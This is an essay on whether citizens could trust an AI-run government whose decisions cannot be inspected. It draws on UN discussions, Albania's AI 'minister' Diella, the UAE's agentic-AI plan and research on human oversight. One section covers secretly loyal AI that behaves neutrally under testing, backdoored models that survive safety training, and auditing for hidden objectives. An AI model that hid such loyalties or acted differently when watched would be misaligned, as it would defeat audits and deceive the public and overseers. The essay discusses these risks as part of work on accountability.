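# Whether to trust an AI-run government whose decisions citizens cannot inspect

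## The question and how it has been raised at the United Nations

In an AI-run government, AI systems choose policies or decide cases rather than only advising the people who do. This is already partly true of ordinary administration. Governments use AI to allocate healthcare and welfare, track undocumented migrants and shape decisions about who stays in jail before trial, according to the philosopher Lazar (2022) in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. As AI takes on more of the work of governing, people have begun to ask whether citizens could ever trust an AI-run government.

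A common argument against trusting an AI-run government is that nobody can inspect how it reaches its decisions. Inspection here means looking at how a decision was made, not checking whether the result was good. The usual reply is that people have always relied on authorities they could not inspect, such as oracles, scriptures, doctors and the software that helps to fly an aircraft. People have raised both arguments in United Nations settings, mostly in fragments, and have meant quite different things by "trust".

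### What people, and two robots, have said

On 7 July 2023 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, presented nine humanoid robots to reporters in Geneva during its AI for Good summit. Someone asked whether robots might make better leaders, given how often humans get things wrong. Sophia, a robot from Hanson Robotics, answered that humanoid robots could lead "with a greater level of efficiency and effectiveness than human leaders". eNCA's *AI robots at UN reckon they could run the world better* (2023) reports the reason Sophia gave, which was that robots lack the biases and emotions that cloud human decisions and can process large amounts of data quickly. When asked whether humans can truly trust machines, another robot, Ameca, answered that trust "is earned, not given", and that transparency is the way to build it.

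None of this counts as testimony. The organisers did not say how far people had scripted the answers. The United Nations' own record of the day, *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER*, reports that the moderator described the event as a showcase for the capabilities "and perhaps the limitations" of current robots. Nextgov's *What AI-powered robots have to say about their future with humanity* (2023) reports that Sophia's creator, sitting beside the robot and looking embarrassed, took the microphone, said he disagreed, and steered it towards partnership between humans and AI. Sophia then gave a revised answer about working together. The eNCA report prints a similar line directly after the boast about leadership, without mentioning the man who probably prompted it. Someone who read only that report would not learn that a person on the stage had changed the robot's stated view on who should lead.

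Still, the two answers could be developed into a real argument. Sophia's was about results, meaning better and faster decisions, while Ameca's was about process. A government could do well on one and badly on the other.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had rejected Ameca's premise five years earlier. In *AI & Global Governance*, an essay for the United Nations University (the UN's research and teaching institution), Bryson (2018) defined trust as a relationship between peers in which one party cannot be certain what the other will do but believes the other's promises. Software is not anyone's peer, so on this definition no one can trust it. She argued that no one should need to, because engineers can build AI so that people know how likely it is to perform its task and the humans behind it answer for any damage.

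Bryson expected the objection that AI is too complex for that. Her answer is the closest these UN sources come to the reply about uninspectable authorities. Societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, she argued, although the brains of the people inside them are "far more inscrutable" than anything humans deliberately build. They do this by keeping accounts and logs of who did what and why. She wanted software makers to keep similar records of who wrote which code, when and why, which libraries and data they used, what tests they ran before release and how they monitored the software afterwards. An organisation that could not prove it had taken this kind of care would be liable.

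Bryson's worked example is the driverless car. She wrote that after every fatal crash, the world knew within a week what the car's sensors had detected, how it had interpreted the readings and why it had acted as it did. That is a good record, but fatal crashes are a favourable case because they are rare and public, and investigators know which few seconds to examine. Refused welfare claims are common, but usually only the claimant notices a refusal, and even they may not know whether it was a mistake. Bryson admitted that much AI falls short of the standard set for cars.

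She also insisted that nobody should ever present an AI system as responsible in itself, or as a legal person. The law deters people because they suffer when they lose status, liberty or property, and no one knows how to build a machine that such losses would affect in the same way. An AI with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company". Her argument therefore applies to opaque systems inside an institution whose staff a court can punish, and does not support a government in which the AI picks the policies and no human being answers for them.

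In the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (May 2026), the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, returned to the same comparison and drew a gloomier lesson from it. He starts from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that limited information and mental capacity limit the decisions people make. AI loosens those limits, but Marwala argues that the result is "rational opacity", a condition in which the most consequential decisions in public life come from processes that no regulator, judge or engineer can fully explain. If a system refuses someone a loan, a benefit or parole and nobody can say why, that person has no meaningful way to appeal.

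He concedes, as many critics of AI do not, that government was always partly opaque. Bias, rules of thumb and organisational complexity have long kept outsiders from seeing how institutions decide, and AI "replaces one form with another". But he thinks this is a bad exchange, because citizens can question a flawed human judgement, appeal against it and, with enough persistence, overturn it, while a biased algorithm can handle millions of decisions a day, faster than those procedures can correct them.

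Marwala offers no case or figures for this last claim, which is as much about the slowness of today's appeal bodies as about the nature of machines. A legislature could create faster ones. He seems to partly agree, since he asks for regulators able to carry out technical audits, explanations for the people affected, and the use of AI to scrutinise AI. But he does not accept a defence based on results alone, writing that legitimacy "requires more than good outcomes".

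Bryson and Marwala disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that human institutions are opaque, and both want identifiable people to answer for what a system does. They disagree about whether records are enough. Bryson thinks they are, because a court can use a good log of who built, tested and ran the system to assign blame. Marwala worries that a person affected by a decision may know exactly which ministry to blame but still have been given no reasons to argue against.

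In 2026 governments got their own forum for such questions, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly had created it by consensus in August 2025, and delegations from 163 countries came to its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A panel of 40 scientists and other experts contributed a preliminary report. In the United Nations' announcement of that report (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand," and the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that AI's capabilities are outpacing scientific understanding. Both men were speaking about humans governing AI. When the Dialogue opened, Guterres did mention AI governing humans, but only as something to avoid. He asked whether the world will govern AI together "or let it govern us", in a statement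 carried by ITU (2026).

Speakers in the session on human rights repeatedly argued against power that people cannot inspect. The United Nations' transcript, *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, was produced by speech recognition and is not an official record, so the exact wording should be treated with some caution, but the general meaning is clear. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, complained that people are being asked to accept "on faith" that AI will improve their lives. He compared them to K, the land surveyor in Kafka's *The Castle*, who spends the novel trying to understand a system that remains closed to him. Poland's delegate warned of systems that reduce a person to a prediction "they can neither understand nor contest". A judge of the Dominican Republic's Supreme Court said that no public institution can justify a decision by saying that the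 system told it to.

Morocco's minister for digital affairs raised the question in the most technical terms. To regulate AI, she said, people must be able to open its black boxes, and even AI researchers sometimes lack the tools to do so. Her own government runs a platform that handles millions of administrative transactions, and at that volume it is very hard to find the exact cause when something goes wrong. She proposed three duties for public services that use chains of AI agents: document which agent does what and when, put an identifiable human in charge of anything that affects rights, and give people redress as fast as the machines act.

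Nobody in that session made the opposite case. Türk came closest, without meaning to, when he said that people trust medicines, cars and aircraft because of safety standards. Few passengers could inspect an aircraft and understand what they saw. On Türk's account, they fly because somebody competent has checked it for them, which supports testing and regulation rather than blind trust.

Alar Karis, the president of Estonia, came a little closer to the question in another session, recorded in the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*. He said that to use AI, a country needs trust in society and government, not in the technology. His example was that any Estonian can trace who has looked at their personal data, whether a doctor or the police, and ask why. But this example concerns access to data, and a trace of who opened a file does not show how a model used what was in it. In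 the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Costa Rica's minister said that declarations of principle cannot create trust and that evidence and safeguards have to build it, a view most delegates seemed to share.

Neither argument is among the four areas of agreement that the co-chairs drew from the two days. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists these as AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The omission is not very surprising, because the delegates had come to discuss AI that governments regulate, buy and use. AI that does the governing was not on the agenda, and judging it requires more exact terms than a three-minute speech allows.

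### What it means for an AI to govern

In a hypothetical state, an AI system runs housing benefit. It sets the policy on who qualifies, how much rent the state will cover, and how far savings count against a claim. It also decides the claims, 1,000,000 a year or about 2,700 a day.

A policy is a general rule or plan for everyone, such as a cap on the rent the state will pay for a single adult. An individual decision applies a rule to one person, such as refusing a woman's claim because of her savings. People can read a policy, argue about it in parliament and study its effects across the whole population. None of that helps the woman, who needs to know whether the system got her savings right and whether the rule applies to her.

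The two can also be opaque in different ways. The AI might publish a clear rent ceiling while nobody can find out why it chose that figure. Or a model trained on past cases might set the payment for each claim directly, and the state may then have no written policy at all. The rule would exist only as a pattern in the model's outputs, and someone would have to reconstruct it from thousands of decisions.

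AI rule also comes in degrees. At the low end, the system recommends what a claimant should get and an official decides. A state that stops there does not have an AI-run government, provided the official really does decide. Türk told the United Nations human rights session that meaningful oversight requires an identified person with the authority, competence, time and independence to do the job, and the power to alter or stop the system. Time is the easiest of these requirements to check. Spending ten minutes on each of the imaginary state's claims would take about 167,000 hours a year, or roughly a hundred full-time officials. If the ministry employs six, the AI is deciding the claims, even if the officials formally do.

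Further along, officials write the policy and the AI decides cases under it. Further still, the AI also writes the policy, as in the imaginary state. Even then, elected people still have final authority if parliament can repeal the AI's rules, overturn its decisions and switch it off, though they may seldom use that authority. If nobody can do these things, the AI has full control, and Bryson's question about which human is responsible for the damage no longer has an obvious answer.

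### Three reasons why outsiders cannot follow a decision

A decision process is opaque when outsiders cannot follow it. Lazar, drawing on earlier work by Jenna Burrell and by Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, traces opacity to secrecy, complexity and inscrutability. These problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can be useless against another, but critics and defenders of AI in government often talk as if they were a single problem.

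Secrecy means that somebody knows how a system works and keeps that knowledge from the people it affects. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that informs decisions in the United States about detaining people before trial. Its owner, Northpointe, treats its workings as proprietary. A parliament can remedy such secrecy by ordering disclosure, either to everyone or, where there is a good reason for confidentiality, to an inspector with a legal right of access. The Netherlands keeps a public register that, its digital minister told the United Nations human rights session, includes all the algorithms its government uses. Such a register addresses the most basic form of secrecy, in which citizens do not know that an algorithm is involved.

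Complexity can keep people from understanding a system even when its makers disclose everything, because there is too much for any one person to grasp. Lazar notes that when OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the training data and even the size of the model secret. But it also published a technical paper of about 100 pages and a 60-page account of risks and safeguards, which showed how many layers the product had. Any given output might be shaped by the original training data, by one of several later rounds of training, or by the filters and moderation software added to the finished model. Lazar expects such systems to become even harder to understand, because they can work without anyone understanding them and adding another component is often worthwhile.

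More disclosure does little to solve the problem of complexity and may add to it. It helps to divide the work among inspectors, document which component did what, and sometimes remove components. The Moroccan minister's proposal to document chains of AI agents is one such remedy. In the imaginary state, an investigator might find that the model had calculated a claim correctly but a fraud filter added later had blocked the payment. Each part made sense to the team that built it, but nobody had looked at the two together.

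Inscrutability is a deeper problem, because even an expert with full access and plenty of time may be able to explain how a machine-learning model works in general but not why it treated a particular case as it did. The model weighs relations among a huge number of variables, billions or more in the largest models, and the patterns it finds may jump, reverse or break off where a human analyst would expect a smooth trend. Lazar says researchers know that the training methods work but not why.

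Neither a court order nor more inspectors will make an inscrutable model understandable. One option is to wait for or fund research that makes the insides of such models readable. Another is to forbid inscrutable models for certain decisions and accept a simpler one that people can follow, though it may be less accurate. The third is to test the results instead of trying to follow the reasoning, which is possible because anyone with access can record a system's inputs and outputs.

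It helps to find out which problem a government has. A ministry that says "the AI is a black box" may mean that scientists cannot explain how the AI works, or that its contract with the supplier forbids it to show anyone the code. In the second case, the ministry could have chosen differently. Governments also make the opposite mistake when they publish all the billions of numbers inside an inscrutable model. This satisfies a demand for openness, but the woman whose claim was refused still doesn't know why.

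### Reliance, trust and the right to rule

Much of the disagreement at the UN comes from the word "trust", which is different from reliance. To rely on something, such as a lift or a bridge, is to act on the expectation that it will work, without crediting it with good will or commitments. Bryson's essay in effect argues that people should rely on AI where they have evidence of how well it performs, and keep trust for beings that can make promises. Her definition is stricter than everyday usage, in which a patient can trust a surgeon who is hardly her peer. But the distinction is sound, and the phrase "trust the AI" obscures it. A citizen of the imaginary state might be asked to rely on the software, or to trust the officials and legislators who installed it and promise to correct it. Karis was talking about the officials. Under full AI control there are no such officials, so a citizen would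 have to either merely rely on the software or credit it with commitments.

Trust also differs from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude, and people can trust something that doesn't deserve it, as a swindler's clients do, or distrust something that does, as many people distrust vaccines that work. If 80 per cent of citizens in the imaginary state told a pollster that they trusted the benefit system, the pollster would learn about the citizens' attitudes, but someone would have to look at the payments to find out whether the system pays the right people the right amounts. A member of the scientific panel told the United Nations human rights session that society may want "appropriate calibrated trust" from AI, presumably meaning trust that rises and falls with how far a system deserves it. Ameca's answer that trust is earned expresses the same idea, but doesn't cover what to do when people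 trust a system before it has earned their trust.

Legitimacy is the right to rule, which is different from ruling well or being accepted. A foreign army might run a city's water supply better than the elected council did, to the relief of most residents, and still have no right to govern there. Lazar argues that there would be cause for concern even if those who hold power through opaque AI systems used it only for justified aims. His reason is that the power of some people over others is in tension with individual freedom, equal standing among citizens and a community's ability to govern itself. He holds that such power needs proper procedures and proper authority, and he adds a publicity requirement, under which citizens must be able to determine that they are governed legitimately.

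The imaginary state could therefore decide all 1,000,000 claims correctly in a year, with satisfied claimants and excellent polls, and it would still be an open question whether the system had the right to decide them. Sophia's argument that robot leaders would make better decisions faster does not address that question.

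## Finding out what the AI decides and who controls it

We need to establish that an AI system is ruling before we can judge whether it has the right to rule. "The AI decided" may mean that a government has handed a decision to a machine. It may also mean that the machine has only been given a title while officials carry on as before, or that people are secretly making the decisions and attributing them to the AI because it suits them.

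If the AI actually makes the decisions, citizens need tests of its results and a way to appeal against them. If its title is only symbolic, auditing the algorithm is pointless because it makes no decisions. If people are secretly ruling through the AI, the evidence is more likely to be in their messages and bank accounts than in the code.

The first step is to identify which decisions the government has delegated and what the system does with each. The answer needs to be specific, because "the AI runs housing" could mean almost anything. A more useful answer is "the AI refuses claims when savings exceed the limit, and no official sees the refusal", which describes a real transfer of power.

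The next question is who set the system's goals, wrote its instructions and trained it, which may be three different groups. In the imaginary state that pays housing benefit, ministers might set the goal of reducing fraud, a contractor might write the system's standing instructions, and a foreign company might have trained the underlying model years earlier. The instructions deserve particular attention because they are easy to change. Someone who adds a line telling the system to refuse any claim with incomplete bank records could stop tens of thousands of payments without a vote in parliament.

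The next question is who can change or stop the system, in practice as well as in law. Parliament may have the legal power to switch it off, but if the ministry has dismissed everyone who used to process claims, doing so would mean that nobody gets paid.

The last question is what the government has published, because outsiders can use documents to check the answers to the other questions. Disclosure laws vary between countries, but a government can always publish more than the law requires. A list of the decisions it has delegated to the AI is much more useful than a minister's speech.

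### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, put an AI system called Diella in charge of public procurement, the state's buying from private firms. He said it would manage and award all public tenders. The mayor of Tirana was then in pretrial detention on suspicion of corruption in awarding public contracts, according to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025). Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" and described Diella as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted at the time that the government had given no details of how humans would oversee the system or what would stop someone manipulating it.

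Diella does useful clerical work, but it does not govern. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents, and that is still its main job. In November 2026, Rama announced that it could handle 19 services there by voice command, finding the right service and filling in the forms for people who struggle with the website, according to Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama*.

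Diella's role in procurement has developed slowly. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that in August 2026, almost a year after the appointment, the government still had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. By then Rama was saying only that it would eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate bids. In November he presented a new system in which a single body will buy on behalf of state institutions. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that firms need not gather the same papers for every bid. A second AI system, Gjoni, is to join Diella and concentrate on procurement. Rama originally promised that Diella would award every contract. Analysing risks can influence who wins a contract,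 but it is a much smaller role.

Diella's legal status is equally modest. Albania's constitution allows anyone eligible for parliament to become a minister, and only citizens aged 18 or over are eligible. The president's decree avoided this problem by making Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Opposition politicians still objected. When Diella appeared on two large screens in parliament to deliver a scripted speech, which included the claim that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", they banged on their tables until the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. They also boycotted the vote on the cabinet (Fortune, 2025).

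Rama has since given much the same account of Diella's status as his critics. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that no machine carries democratic legitimacy, and that every decision affecting the public must be backed by a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held accountable. Bryson takes a similar view. Rama's account implies that Diella is a digital assistant with a minister's title, that he answers for it, and that Albania does not have an AI-run government.

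AKSHI, the National Agency for the Information Society, can access and change Diella. It built the system with help from Microsoft and, according to Koha, operates it along with the rest of the government's digital infrastructure. Tirana Times reported that around the end of 2025, prosecutors had AKSHI's director and deputy director placed under house arrest in an operation against eight people. Prosecutors suspect the two of belonging to a criminal group that systematically rigged the agency's own tenders.

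The case was still open in November 2026, when the former director reported to the special prosecutor's office as the terms of her release required. According to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*, prosecutors suspect officials of favouring certain companies by writing unlawful criteria into tenders, and others of intimidating rival bidders until they withdrew their appeals. The prosecutors have seized assets worth €40 million. In August, IntelliNews reported that nobody had yet been indicted, and that the suspect tenders did not include the development of Diella.

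In the harshest criticism, *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, Sula (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for a petty scheme to embezzle public money. The accusations against AKSHI do not establish this, and nobody has produced evidence that officials tampered with Diella or created it to hide anything. The accusations are still serious, because Rama presented Diella as the cure for corrupt tenders and the people who control it are now under investigation over corrupt tenders.

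*AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy brief for the European Movement in Albania, argues that the country's ambitions have outpaced the legal, institutional and technical foundations it would need to use AI accountably. Rama partly answered this in November 2026, when he said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the procurement process by hand and that the process would "not be closed off on Diella's screen", according to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*. If the government keeps that promise, it will matter much less whether anyone can understand the model, because losing bidders can compare the bids with the criteria directly. But the right to check is of little use to bidders who are afraid to complain, and prosecutors allege that kind of fear in the AKSHI case.

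Diella is also the subject of a €1 million lawsuit. The actor Anila Bisha agreed to lend her face and voice to the assistant on e-Albania, but says she never agreed to play a minister. An administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). The case concerns personal data, so it will probably not settle whether a machine can hold office, but the list of defendants is a decent guide to who is behind the minister. DW reported that Bisha sued the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama and the private company that helped produce the avatar, but not Diella itself.

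### The Emirates' plan for half of government

The United Arab Emirates has announced a plan that is much closer to real delegation, with far less showmanship. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that within two years the government would move 50 per cent of its sectors and services to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out chains of actions on their own. The government's own statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making".

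The statement is less clear about which decisions the government will delegate. Sheikh Mohammed said that AI can now run a series of actions "without human intervention", but he then called it a partner that would "support decisions". An official could quote the speech as evidence either that machines will make decisions or that they will only help. The government has also not said what the 50 per cent figure counts. Half of all services might mean only routine ones, such as renewing parking permits, or it might include those that decide who may live in the country.

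In May the cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase. The announcement, Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, identifies them only as services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. It doesn't specify which decisions AI agents will make, so a resident can't tell from it whether an agent might refuse their visa.

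Finding out who is in charge is much easier. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the project, and the minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, chairs the taskforce that runs it. In each ministry, a team under the minister sets targets and chooses the indicators for judging success. The government plans to train 80,000 employees. Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026), a technology company's news post, reports that more than 100 federal officials met on 9 August to begin the next stage under the principle "human leads, AI enables".

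Officially, named people keep control, but they have strong reasons not to use it. Sheikh Mohammed said that for two years the government will assess ministers and heads of agencies partly on how quickly they adopt the new system. A minister who halts an AI agent because it is refusing too many people will look slow. The minister's own team also picks the measures of success, and it is unlikely to pick one that makes the minister look bad.

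Little outside the executive can stop the project. The Federal National Council, the country's parliament, is mainly advisory, and voters choose only half of its 40 members. Marwala's general objection to automated government is that machines make decisions faster than appeals can correct them. This objection has more force in the Emirates than in a country where parliament can repeal the programme. The cabinet seems to understand the problem in healthcare. At the same May meeting, it commissioned a law on healthcare AI that will cover legal liability and patients' rights. The announcement includes nothing equivalent for the other services.

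Defenders of the plan can fairly reply that it is new, that the rollout is in phases, and that the government has promised to assess performance along the way. A fast, accurate permit office would benefit people who now wait weeks. But the government could do all of this and still publish a list of the decisions the agents will make, at almost no cost.

### Sensay Island

The claims made for Sensay Island go furthest, although it has the least to govern. Sensay, a company that makes AI replicas of people, announced in 2025 that it would put a small island off Palawan, in the Philippines, under a cabinet of replicas of historical figures. Marcus Aurelius would be president and Winston Churchill prime minister, with Eleanor Roosevelt and Nelson Mandela among the ministers. The company said that it would train each replica on the real person's writings and speeches, and that the cabinet would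 debate and vote on policies.

No country recognises the island as a state. It remains part of the Philippines no matter who holds the land, so Philippine courts, taxes and police have authority there whatever Churchill's replica decides. The decisions delegated to the AI are roughly those a resort's management would make.

The island still shows how much power lies in the choice of training and instructions. Marcus Aurelius left one book of private reflections and some letters, which contain no guidance on sewage or mooring fees. A replica has to get those answers from the underlying model and from the instructions Sensay's staff have given it. The company also chose the members of the cabinet, and could presumably replace an uncooperative one with one that was more agreeable. A visitor who believed that Marcus Aurelius was in charge would be wrong, both because the replica isn't him and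 because the company controls it.

### Whether a human signature is a safeguard

Governments that delegate decisions to AI often promise that an official will approve each one. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) compared 41 policies that rely on this kind of safeguard with the evidence on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system and leaves a junior official to take the blame when it fails.

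Some of that evidence comes from Green's own experiments. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked 554 people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. People who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not tell how accurate either they or the algorithm had been. The score also tended to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. However, the participants were members of the public earning small sums, and a judge might do better.

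*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine because it is a machine. The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and the last group were civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert, so the experiments did not find automation bias. In the second experiment, people were more inclined to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had just made them wary.

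The most encouraging study comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-protection hotline see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to investigate a family. For a time, a technical fault gave them wrong scores for some calls. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. Staff had also heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so they did not have to rely on the score alone.

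Newer studies of people making decisions with AI are less reassuring. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) tested about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy on hiring and lending decisions and found that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) examined bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a risk score before deciding. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions noticeably more accurate, but the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. That is a reason to be wary of concluding from Green's work that humans should simply be removed from the decisions.

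Review can even add mistakes. Suppose the AI in the imaginary state decides 1,000,000 claims and gets 3 per cent, or 30,000, wrong. Officials review every claim and correct 40 per cent of the errors, or 12,000. But they also overturn 2 per cent of the 970,000 correct decisions, creating 19,400 new errors. The state ends up with 37,400 wrong decisions, 7,400 more than without review. With other rates, review would reduce the number of errors, and the state can only find out whether it does by measuring how many errors officials correct and how many they create.

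A ministry can fairly easily measure how well officials oversee the machine. It can mix a few hundred deliberately wrong recommendations into their queue, count how many they approve, and correct those before any harm is done. It can also publish how long officials spend on each case and how often they disagree with the machine. It should check whether they have information that the machine lacks, since that seems to be what helped in Allegheny County. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show that its form of oversight works, before adopting it. The Emirates have instead set a deadline for adoption first, with indicators to follow.

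### Whose interests the system serves

Even careful reviewers look for ordinary mistakes, and may miss a system built to favour its makers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and some of them may refuse. Someone who controls AI systems that can do these people's work no longer needs their cooperation.

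The systems might be openly loyal to a head of government, which the public could at least see. Davidson and his co-authors also consider secret loyalties. A secretly loyal system would behave neutrally in tests and in nearly all its daily work, and favour the person it served only when it mattered. If AI systems help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. In the imaginary state, the benefit system might take three weeks longer to decide claims in districts that vote for the opposition. A check of individual decisions would find nothing wrong, because the system would still decide every claim correctly.

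The authors describe a risk without reporting a case, but parts of it are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether four teams of investigators could discover a hidden goal that the researchers had trained into a model. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internals and its training data, while the team that failed could only question the model, as a member of the public would.

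A government that wants to rule out hidden loyalties has to let independent investigators examine the training data and the model, as well as test the finished product. It also needs to know that the version they examined is the one it is running. Albania's government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, which is a good start, but an audit of decisions would not necessarily reveal who shaped the system that made them.

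Rama seems to take this danger seriously. In the same speech to the General Assembly, he said that an AI perfectly obeying the wrong person is a more immediate risk than one that stops obeying humanity, according to Mesazhi's *Rama*.

He also makes the best-known case for taking the risk. Technology "has no friends", he told The New York Times in January 2026, in a remark that Ta Nea reprinted. He added that it doesn't accept coffee or fear reprisals, whereas Albania is a country of cousins, where officials struggle to be entirely impartial. This argument is serious, because people who warn about hidden loyalties in machines sometimes forget how common favoritism is among officials. When a clerk steers contracts to his brother-in-law, citizens may not know whose interests he is serving, and they can't inspect his reasoning either.

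Evidence from simpler technology gives the argument some support. Sean Lewis-Faupel and colleagues (2016) studied what happened when India and Indonesia moved bidding for public works online, in *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* Governments did not pay lower prices, although a drop would be expected if the change had stamped out overcharging. But roads in India got better, projects in Indonesia had shorter delays, and more of the winners came from outside the region. Online bidding, which does not require AI, makes it harder for a local official to keep outsiders away.

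How much an AI minister could reduce corruption depends on where in the procurement process it happens. The AI could stop an official from taking a bribe to raise a weak bid's score, provided that nobody bribed the people who run it. In the AKSHI case, prosecutors allege that officials wrote the criteria to suit favoured companies and that others frightened competitors into dropping their appeals. An AI that scored the remaining bids correctly against those criteria would still have picked the favoured companies.

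## The case that a government nobody can inspect should not be trusted

In the imaginary state, an AI runs housing benefit and nobody can follow how it decides. Many people would refuse to trust it for that reason alone, but their objections would differ. Some would object that they have no evidence it works. Others would object even if it worked perfectly, either because they could not tell whether it had the right to rule or because they had no part in its decisions. These objections need separate answers, since good test results would address only the first.

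### No inspection, no evidence

The argument from evidence runs like this:

1. It is reasonable to trust a government only if there is good evidence that it deserves trust.
2. The only good evidence comes from inspecting how the government reaches its decisions.
3. Nobody can inspect how an opaque AI-run government reaches its decisions.
4. So it is not reasonable to trust an opaque AI-run government.

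The conclusion follows, and premise 1 is hard to dispute, but premise 2, which people usually leave unstated, looks much too strong. People who cannot inspect how a model works can still get other evidence about its reliability. If auditors recheck 2,000 of the imaginary state's claims, chosen at random, and find 60 wrong, they know that the error rate is probably between 2 and 4 per cent, even if they have no idea how the model works.

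The usual example is medicine, where most patients would choose a treatment that works better, even if nobody knows why, over one that doctors can explain. Lazar accepts this, but he thinks medicine has advantages that government often lacks. Researchers can test a drug in controlled trials, and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, who want them to get well. A ministry may instead want to save money, and its results may be impossible to check. When a judge detains a defendant because an algorithm predicts that he will be rearrested, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

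He is right about any one defendant but too pessimistic about the system as a whole. The researchers in the Dane County bail experiment could still estimate the average effect of risk scores. Such experiments are harder to run on policies. Auditors can check whether the AI got a woman's savings right, but it may take 20 years to learn whether it was wise to cap rents instead of building more homes, and economists will probably still disagree then.

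A good record also leaves some doubts that inspection might settle. The system may have been right by luck, or it may behave well only in the conditions it has met so far, as a system secretly loyal to a particular person or group would.

So the argument fails as a general objection to opaque government, but anyone who rejects premise 2 still has to produce the other evidence. A government that publishes neither its reasoning nor its error rates can't defend itself by saying that error rates would have been enough to justify trust.

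### Power that people can see is rightful

Even if the evidence is excellent, many philosophers would still object, because they think rulers must exercise power in a way that the public can see is rightful. Immanuel Kant gave the classic version of this view in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public.

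The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains the limits of Kant's publicity test. Kant meant it only as a way to detect wrongs, so a principle can pass and still be unjust. He had an ideal, rational public in mind, so an opinion poll can't settle whether a principle passes. The test applies to the principle behind an action, so the details can stay secret. If the police announced the date of a raid on the local mafia, the mafia would hide, but that does not make the raid unjust.

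In the imaginary state, a rational public would probably accept the principle "we look for fraud using signals that we do not disclose", but no rational public would accept "we pay claimants late in districts that vote for the opposition".

Kant's own examples show a weakness in his test. He thought a ruler with irresistible power could openly announce that he would put rebels to death, because the announcement would not frustrate his purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this reasoning, the stronger a despot is, the more he can do openly and still pass the test. An AI with full control of a state might pass very easily. And if a model sets each payment directly, without a written policy, there is no principle to test.

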